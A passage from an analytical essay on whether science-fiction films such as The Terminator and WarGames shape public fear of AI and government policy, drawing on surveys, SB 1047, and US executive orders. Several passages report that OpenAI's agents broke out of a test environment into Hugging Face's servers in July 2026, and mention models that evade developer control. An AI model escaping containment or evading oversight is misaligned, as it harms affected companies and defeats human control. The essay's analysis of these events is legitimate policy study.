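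But the students mostly did not believe the films. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and most thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it. They tended to place the worst scenarios 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more favorable to AI because they found the films so consistently negative. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own use of programs like ChatGPT.

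Sixty students in one city cannot represent the public, but the imagination gap matters to the argument about delay. Nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a cure had come sooner, which is already a problem for opponents of a slowdown. If people can also picture a war with machines more easily than a world without cancer, the harm from delay will seem less real to them, even if they don't expect the war.

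Even some hopeful stories about AI worry the British public. In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about eight common stories of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, in which AI makes daily life easier or helps people live longer, excited people more than they worried them. The other two hopeful stories, of AI as a perfect friend and as a source of military power, caused more concern than excitement. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. This looks like the influence of fiction, but news editors who illustrate AI stories with robots could also have caused it.

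Skynet is famous, but few people mention it unprompted. Brewer and colleagues asked their 1,936 participants what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2 percent, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Many more said "robots". People who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than people who did not.

Views also differ by country. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. In all four countries, the best-known story about AI in war was that it gives armies smarter weapons. The story of machines overthrowing their makers was also familiar but had little influence in Japan. Many respondents, especially Americans, worried about someone using AI for bad purposes. Bode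 and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may be less influential than is widely assumed.

### From fear to policy

Bode and colleagues also asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating military AI. In India 57 percent said yes, as did 51 percent in the United States and 39 percent in France, while 51 percent of Japanese respondents were unsure. When asked how it had influenced them, 42 percent of Americans and at least half of respondents in each of the other countries said they did not know, which makes these figures weaker evidence that fiction affects policy preferences.

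People are often poor judges of what has shaped their opinions. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people confidently give reasons for their choices that have nothing to do with the real causes. Someone who says films influenced them may only be giving a plausible explanation, and someone who denies it may also be wrong. Bode and colleagues sensibly decline to say how much popular culture affects attitudes to regulation.

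Practical arguments can change which policies people support. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), political scientist Michael Horowitz's reply to Carpenter, explains that public support for autonomous weapons rises when people hear reasons why the weapons might be necessary. In Horowitz's experiments, Americans became more willing to develop the weapons if other countries were doing so, and more willing to use them if they would protect American troops. The name "killer robots" had made almost no difference. A claim about China may therefore influence opinion on AI policy more than a reference to Skynet, though Horowitz tested opinions on weapons, not on superintelligence.

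Campaigners who want to slow AI down have reason to wonder whether extinction is the right subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

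Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to care about a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. Films give people a picture of the danger, but the researchers think films also lead people to group it with comic-book villains.

The test measures which messages people prefer when they have to choose. A message about extinction could still have an effect, because some theme must rank last even if all six are persuasive. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or called a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average a lot, as an odd line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The messages were also text, so the test did not measure what a film would do. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi,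 headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe.

Polls measure fear of AI more directly. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 38 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share was 52 percent in August 2023 and 50 percent in June 2025. *The Terminator* did not change over that period, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. ChatGPT and the news about it are much better explanations. The film may still have affected how people interpreted the news, which is roughly what Bingaman and colleagues' result would suggest.

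In Monmouth University polls, the share of Americans worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence also rose, from 44 percent in 2015 to 55 percent in early 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues found that about 60 percent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share was steady in 2025. But people in their own survey of five Western countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, so worry about AI may not affect how they vote.

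Large majorities have also favored going more slowly. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favors regulation, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. That October, in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built.

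Pew reported in April 2025 that only 17 percent of American adults thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed. Both groups were more hopeful about medicine, where 44 percent of the public and 84 percent of the experts expected a positive effect.

These low expectations make the support for a slowdown hard to interpret. Someone who doubts that AI will do much good sees little to lose from delay, and none of these slowdown questions mentioned patients who might die waiting for a treatment. Gallup's question came closest to a real choice because it presented slower development as the tradeoff. A pollster could instead ask how many years of delay people would accept to halve the risk of a catastrophe, if the delay also meant later cures for cancer. The answers to that question might be much less lopsided.

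All these polls predate the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the resignations and warnings that September, so they serve only as a baseline. Even a sharp rise in fear afterward would not show that films were responsible, because people heard about a real attack by AI agents and heard the name "Skynet Day" at about the same time. Separating the two effects would have required describing the break-in to two randomly assigned groups and using the nickname with only one of them.

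### The missing experiment

There is little evidence that the public fears AI because of *The Terminator*. A label, a picture or a reminder of films hardly changes most people's answers, and frequent viewers are not consistently more afraid. The films have clearly given people a way to talk about AI going wrong, which may matter when the news seems to show that happening. But the evidence is too weak to rule out that watching such a film has a moderate effect, or that growing up in a culture full of them has a large one.

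An obvious next step would be to assign volunteers at random to watch *The Terminator*, a film with a friendly AI, or an equally violent film with no AI. The violent film without AI would let researchers separate fear of machines from the general effect of watching violence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found for text, they would need about 540 people in each group, roughly 20 times as many as Appel and colleagues had.

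The researchers should ask about AI several weeks later, so that the immediate fright has faded, and in what looks like an unrelated survey, so that participants don't guess the purpose. They should ask separately how bad a takeover by AI would be and how likely it is, because the climate film moved worry and belief in opposite directions. They should also ask participants to choose between policies with realistic costs, and give them a chance to act, for example by writing to a legislator.

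Even this would measure only the effect of seeing the film again, or of seeing it for the first time after years of hearing about it. Researchers cannot assign people to grow up without Skynet, but they could get somewhat closer to that comparison by recruiting teenagers who don't know the story, or by surveying the same people before and after a major new AI film opens, in places where it opens on different dates.

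## Has fiction pushed governments to act?

A film that hardly changes the average viewer's mind could still change policy if the president of the United States sees it. Officials mention films when they talk about AI, and some government decisions look like responses to a film's plot. But an official who mentions a film may have been planning to act anyway.

Good evidence that fiction pushed a government to act would have three parts. An official involved in the decision cites the film, the decision comes afterward, and there is some reason to think the government would have decided differently or later without the film. That reason is usually the hardest to find. It could be a warning that officials had ignored until the film came out, or a rule that makes little sense except as a response to the plot.

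This section examines four cases in which fiction may have pushed governments to act: American computer security policy after the hacker film *WarGames*, the campaign against autonomous weapons, the rule that humans must decide on nuclear launches, and President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which he signed after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film.

| | Did an official cite a film? | Did a decision follow? | Would it have differed without the film? | Evidence of influence |
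|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer security** | Yes, the president | Yes | It would probably have come later | Strong on timing, weaker on content |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Yes, several times | No treaty, and the Pentagon's rules came first | No sign of it | Weak |
| **Nuclear launch** | Not in the official texts | Yes | No sign of it | Very weak |
| **Biden's AI order** | Yes, an aide | Yes | Probably not | Weak |

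### WarGames and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for video games dials into a computer at NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts World War III. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and Reagan Library documents to reconstruct the White House's response. The film opened on June 3, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the following night. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* gives June 8 as the date Reagan interrupted a White House meeting on nuclear arms talks to describe the plot. Nobody else in the room had seen the film. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey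 told him, "the problem is much worse than you think".

The question led to a series of studies, and 15 months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers. It described these systems as "highly susceptible to interception" and put the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, in charge of protecting the country's computers.

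The main reason to think *WarGames* made a difference is that experts had been warning about the problem for years before it came out. In April 1967, Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation think tank, explained that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer that many users shared over a network. According to Kaplan, a small group of scientists and spies had this worry for more than a decade, but it reached top policymakers only after Reagan saw the film.

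The government was already working on telecommunications and computer security before *WarGames*, however. President Jimmy Carter had issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, which NSDD-145 replaced. The Pentagon had set up a computer security center at the NSA in 1981, and the center published its standards for secure computers in August 1983, too soon after the film for Reagan's question to have prompted them. That summer, the press also began reporting on the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Some directive would probably have come within a few years anyway, but *WarGames* seems to have brought it forward and gained it the president's support.

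Congress passed its first computer crime law in October 1984, after similar bills introduced since 1977 had failed. A House committee's report on the law cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. But legislators had also heard testimony from one of the 414s, so we can't tell how much the film contributed.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. That is fair, but Ware deserves some of the credit. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had gone to see him because they doubted that an outsider could phone a NORAD computer. Ware, who had helped design NORAD's actual software, told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home on weekends. The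 film that alarmed Reagan got its premise from an expert, which is another reason not to dismiss a fear because it came from a film.

Reagan also responded to only half the plot. NSDD-145 concerned intruders and eavesdroppers, and did nothing about computers in charge of weapons. The half he left out is much closer to Skynet. In the film, the military has moved launch decisions from its missile crews to a computer, which can't tell a game from a war and keeps trying to fire the missiles after the boy stops playing.

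The danger was real, but the government overreached in responding to it. The law barred the NSA from spying on Americans, yet the directive gave it authority over business and personal computers as well as the government's. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, sponsored a law that overrode the directive.

### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has worked since 2013 for a treaty against autonomous weapons, and its name is likely to remind people of *The Terminator*.

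Good Authority traces the campaigners' concern to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control rather than to the film. This network of scientists and philosophers raised the issue in 2009 because real military robots seemed to be leaving humans out of decisions about whom to attack. Its mission statement does not mention science fiction.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. Carpenter was interested in what scholars call constitutive effects, meaning that fiction may shape how people understand an issue without causing any particular decision. Such effects are worth studying but hard to prove or disprove. Campaigners did use films at times. Carpenter's references include two 2014 articles by Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages"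 and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The campaigners seem to have used fiction to explain a worry they already had.

Military officials have also borrowed language from the Terminator films. In January 2016 General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum", the question of what happens when a machine that can kill also has an intelligence of its own. He asked how commanders could be certain what such a machine would do. Around the same time Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals built "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people could. Selva's concern seems to be a reason for restraint, but officials could easily use Work's to justify building faster machines.

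Neither remark could have prompted the Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, which was issued earlier, in November 2012. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve some kinds before development and again before use. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, a concern more about faulty equipment than about machines rebelling. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment.

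In *Machine Guardians* (2023), Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode looked for a subtler influence. They identified the stories about intelligent machines in the first two *Terminator* films, then searched for them in the papers the United States submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2022. They found the hopeful stories, such as the one in the second film, where the heroes have reprogrammed a Terminator to protect a boy and obey him. The American papers likewise presented autonomous weapons as machines that would protect people, follow human commands and shoot with superhuman accuracy. Watts and Bode conclude that the films can support arguments against regulation as well as for it.

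Their study usefully corrects the idea that *The Terminator* only helps the campaigners, but it is thin evidence that the film influenced American policy. Armies have long defended new weapons by promising that they will be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and they would presumably have done so even if the film had never had a sequel. To show influence, we would need a draft or a negotiator's recollection that connects the argument to the film.

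The talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have not yet produced a treaty. The convention has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on October 29, 2026, and that a Peruvian diplomat had proposed negotiating a draft treaty text by 2028. The member countries met in Geneva the following month. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Chronicle.lu, 2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

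The meeting ended after 4 a.m. on November 21 with an agreement to spend two more years working on possible rules, which might not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Future of Life Institute cofounder Max Tegmark complaining that countries had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

The campaign has put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda and kept them there, and its name may have helped. In surveys, calling the weapons "killer robots" barely changed the public's answers, but Carpenter thought the term affected how the media covered the campaign. We can infer little about the imagery's effect from the lack of a treaty, because a campaign with a duller name would have faced the same vetoes.

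### Who decides on a nuclear launch

In the film, Skynet's war begins after the military removes human decisions from strategic defense. American policy now rules out that step for nuclear weapons. Of the four cases, this policy matches the film most closely, but it also has the least evidence that the film was responsible.

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass, but Congress included a milder version in the annual defense act of December 2024, as a statement of policy that does not restrict spending. Under that statement, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires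 "positive human actions".

A month earlier, Biden had met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Peru. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries had jointly affirmed this, though they did not agree on any way to verify compliance.

None of these texts mentions Skynet. Markey came closest when he announced the bill, saying that humans and "not robots" must hold the power to launch nuclear weapons. The sponsors based their case on existing policy. A national commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon had committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop". Officials could also learn from real accidents. In 1979 someone loaded a training program into NORAD's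 computers, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers had to check with radar and satellite stations to confirm that there was no attack.

The film may have made automated launch embarrassing to propose, an effect that official texts would not record. In 2019 two American defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online journal War on the Rocks that the United States might need an AI-based system to respond to a nuclear attack, because missiles were becoming too fast for human deliberation. They conceded that readers would think of Skynet and of the computer in *WarGames*. Officials and others may have kept similar ideas to themselves, but nobody can count how many did.

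### Biden and the Entity

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required the developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order*, that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if the president had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

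Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. But Reed had said only that the film gave Biden more to worry about, which implies that Biden was already worried.

The dates make it unlikely that the film had much influence. It opened in American cinemas on July 12, 2023, and on July 21 the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. Biden had already met civil society groups in San Francisco in June to discuss AI. According to Boak and O'Brien, the drafting followed months of meetings with scientists, executives and advocates, and Biden felt that the government had acted too late on social media.

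The order's definition of the most powerful models includes those that could evade human control through deception, as the Entity does in the film. But AI researchers had been writing about that danger for years. The order also deals with fraud, privacy, civil rights and workers, and the film isn't needed to explain any of these. Its provisions on labeling AI-generated content have a better-documented origin. Biden had seen real demonstrations that were as easy to grasp as a film, including fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could imitate a voice from three seconds of recording.

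### What a film can do for a warning

A film makes an unfamiliar danger easy to picture. Readers of Ware's 1967 paper on networks had to imagine a kind of crime that hardly existed, while Reagan watched a boy commit it in *WarGames*. Because of the availability heuristic, a president who has just seen an example of a danger is more likely to ask about it.

Films also give officials a shared reference. Selva could say "Terminator conundrum" to an audience in Washington and expect everyone to understand roughly what he meant. This saves time, but people who share the reference may still disagree about what to do, as Selva's and Work's different uses of it suggest. Reagan's question also came from a film, but he had to explain the whole plot to people who hadn't seen it.

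*WarGames* led to action partly because experts could answer that question. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official whom Vessey asked to look into it, knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and that other countries could one day do the same to the United States. A president who asked the same question after watching *The Terminator* would get a much less useful answer, because experts disagree and have no comparable experience to draw on. A narrower question would work better, such as whether AI agents can break out of one company's test environment and into another company's servers. Experts might have argued about that in early 2026, but since the Hugging Face incident they can answer yes.

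### The wrong picture

The picture that makes a danger memorable can also be inaccurate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* quotes Timnit Gebru on pop culture's "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". The enemy in Cameron's films is a software system, Skynet, but newspapers illustrate articles about AI with the metal skeleton it sends to kill people. An official with that picture in mind may look for danger in walking robots and miss a program that selects targets for human pilots, or an AI agent that steals passwords.

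Autonomous weapons rarely look like people. Most of those that worry campaigners are drones and missiles that search an area and strike whatever matches a target profile. They don't need to understand or want anything. The main fears are that they will hit the wrong people and that nobody will be responsible when they do.

Diplomats who imagine autonomous weapons as thinking machines can support a ban that affects nothing anyone is building. In 2018 China told the UN talks that unacceptable autonomous weapons would have several characteristics, including being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to exceed human expectations. Existing drones barely fit that description, which is much closer to a Terminator. Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and a House of Lords committee criticized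 the definition that year for being out of step with other governments'. There is no evidence that either government took its definition from a film, and both had an obvious interest in keeping their options open. But a public that expects killer robots to be intelligent is less likely to notice how little such a definition covers.

Some people think the imagery also hurt the campaigners by making them easier to mock. According to Good Authority, opponents accused them of "hyperbole" to discredit them. In New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Christopher Ford, a senior arms control official in Donald Trump's first administration, complains of "endless Terminator tropes" and blames activists for them. His complaint suggests that the comparison irritated him, and the comparison may have made the campaign easier to dismiss, but neither is evidence that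 the United States would otherwise have supported a treaty. Like Russia, the United States wants to be free to develop autonomous weapons, which is reason enough to oppose one.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute tried to replace the Skynet image with *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Stuart Russell in which swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt down students and politicians. Campaigners showed it at the UN talks in Geneva. Unlike Skynet, the drones have no minds or grudge against humanity, and people program them to kill. The film prompted an argument about actual drones. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, objected that it still misled viewers by assuming that governments would mass-produce such weapons and that nobody would develop defenses against them. Russell and three colleagues replied that defenses against large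 swarms did not yet exist.

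## Has the label "science fiction" stopped governments from acting?

People who want governments to ignore warnings about AI also invoke films. They usually argue that because the danger resembles a film plot, it is fictional and needs no policy. If legislators accept this argument, *The Terminator* could leave a country less safe, even though Cameron says he meant it as a warning.

### When "that's just a film" is a fair objection

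Dismissing a danger as "science fiction" is another case of the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin. Screenwriters use real dangers as well as invented ones. *Contagion* (2011), for example, is about a bat virus that spreads around the world.

Still, people may overestimate the likelihood of a danger that resembles a film. Films add details, which can make a story feel more likely even though each one makes it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the California flood is only one of many ways the first event could happen. Someone who pictures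 losing control of AI with robot armies and a nuclear war may make the same mistake.

The "science fiction" objection is fairer when the people making it ask for evidence. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that governments should "lead with science, not science fiction". Asking for evidence is reasonable if the person asking can say what would change their mind, and if somebody could collect that evidence before the harm happens. For example, it is fair to ask for test results on whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, since developers can run that test, but much less fair to ask for a case in which a model has already killed thousands of people.

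Dismissing a proposal because of who supports it ignores the evidence. Fortune (2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of groups supporting a California AI bill with "EA just doing EA things." EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into work on existential risk. Tan's remark was about the bill's supporters and did not address its contents.

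### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test whether a model could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on the power grid, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk if it could. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down any model still in their possession. Wiener told Vox journalist Piper (2024) that he had rejected requiring a license. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1.

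Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who cowrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, and the writer Daniel Jeffries both said the bill rested on science fiction fears, according to Slashdot's *From Sci-Fi To State Law*, which reproduces an Ars Technica article. The article's reporter added "hello, Skynet?" after the bill's list of weapons. Prominent people in the industry also dismissed the worries as science fiction, including many who had once raised safety concerns themselves, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*.

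Wiener complained to Piper that some opponents called the danger science fiction and then said they couldn't possibly be liable if the catastrophes happened. A company can consistently think a disaster very unlikely and still fear vague rules and legal bills. But the less likely it thinks a disaster is, the less this liability should worry it. That was especially true after Wiener agreed to an amendment that, KQED reports, stopped the state's attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred.

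Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, also responded to the "science fiction" label. The bill was about dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on banks and power grids. Whatever people thought of *Terminator*-style existential risks, he wrote, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation".

That was sensible politics, but it left out that the bill also covered harm from a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", according to the Ars Technica article. The shutdown rule makes the most sense as a protection against that kind of harm. Ridicule didn't remove these provisions, but it may have made the bill's author reluctant to defend them.

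In a 2024 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a better case against the bill without mentioning films. She argued that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She added that developers did not yet have standardized tests to determine with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm.

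The point about tests is serious, because a law can't do much good by requiring a test that nobody knows how to run. The point about evidence is weaker, since developers would find the evidence by testing. Wiener replied in his letter that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, they would never pass anything.

### Why the governor said no

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size instead of actual risk, and that it ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

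He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he never called the danger fiction. He also wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

Some of these reasons are weak. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover more models. And a model can do harm before anyone puts it to use, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test in July 2026. (SB 1047 might not have prevented that, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, which is the kind of testing the bill would have required.)

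A veto message doesn't have to give the real reasons for a veto. The governor began this one by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Much of the industry opposed the bill, as did Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, three members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area. Li had warned that the bill would "stifle innovation" and hurt academic research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A governor would take such objections seriously even if there were no films about AI.

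There is better evidence that other rhetoric affected the bill. Brookings reports that possible misrepresentations of the bill's text influenced the final amendments. Wiener discussed one such claim, a rumor that the bill would send developers to prison, in an interview with the legal website Lawfare, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). A rumor like that works by frightening people in the industry rather than making fun of them.

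After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to a California State Senate press release, it turns AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The largest developers must now publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, but the law doesn't require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

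SB 53 also has a size threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Newsom therefore accepted a threshold he had criticized and the most Skynet-like danger in the definition, in a law that required much less of companies. This suggests that the burden on the industry mattered more to him than whether the danger sounded like science fiction.

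### Washington before and after Mythos

In Washington, an election brought the first change. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* that the United States did not sign a declaration on responsible AI that more than 60 countries, including China, signed.

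Vance's argument in Paris was mainly economic. He said that too many rules could kill the industry and that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris at the time, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that Vance had also said safety couldn't be thrown aside entirely and had called for protecting AI and chips from theft.

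Other officials were more scornful. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, told Stanford HAI that worries about AI consciousness were still science fiction but that it was dangerously shortsighted to dismiss safety concerns.

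In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety." The following spring, the administration asked the same office for help.

Anthropic built a model, Mythos, so good at finding and exploiting security holes that the government considered it a national security risk. Platformer, drawing on a New York Times report, describes White House discussions of a formal government review of new models before release, which Trump's officials had mocked when it was Biden's idea. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed center early access to their models. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120.

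This change in federal policy is the easiest to explain. Officials didn't have to settle any argument about superintelligence before acting, because they could see what Mythos did, and the National Security Agency was using it to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products. In that respect the episode resembles the aftermath of *WarGames*, though this time the question was raised by a real program instead of a film. The concern was also about misuse, so people who thought loss of control was nonsense could still support a review.

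Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Wiener had thought licensing too heavy-handed for SB 1047.

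An existing dispute between the government and Anthropic may partly explain the withdrawal. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and officials had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". But the request to OpenAI suggests that the models' abilities also mattered.

### Hoaxes, Trojan horses and Frankenstein

By mid-September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon and other insiders had given warnings, and Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. On September 14, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump assuring a technology conference by phone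 that "the robots will not be taking over".

Calling the fear a "hoax" is a more serious accusation than calling it "science fiction", because it implies that somebody is lying to worried people, not just that they are confused. Trump put the fear in the same category as climate change and the investigation of his ties to Russia. Sacks and his podcast cohosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" connected with the coming midterm elections, but neither their claim nor Trump's is about what AI systems can do.

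Trump's posts were also inconsistent. He took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which would hardly have been necessary if the danger were imaginary. He was suspicious of executives who wanted rules that could bankrupt their own companies, but if the rules would really do that, asking for them is a reason to think the executives were sincere.

Vance told reporters that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain. In the same conversation, he said the administration was concerned about the risks and wanted to "regulate smartly".

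Within days Vance changed his complaint. On the *All-In* podcast, he said everybody he knew considered Amodei earnest and "it's not about regulatory capture", Times of Oman reports. He now objected that people who believed they were building Frankenstein had asked for "a one-world governance structure" instead of stopping. If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defenses and give them to the companies asking for them.

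This use of Frankenstein accepts the danger, at least for the sake of argument, but treats it as the companies' responsibility. That doesn't work well as policy, because if one company stops, its rivals carry on, as the administration itself argues when the rival is China. Anthropic also wasn't solely responsible for the shortage of defensive tools, since the White House had opposed wider access to Mythos that spring.

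Vance has also expressed unease about AI himself. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) quotes an interview with a Christian podcaster in which he used that phrase about some AI practices. In early October he compared the alarm over AI and the attempts to regulate it with the authorities' response to COVID-19, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Because COVID was a real disease, the comparison implies that governments overreact to real dangers.

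### The Accord and the election

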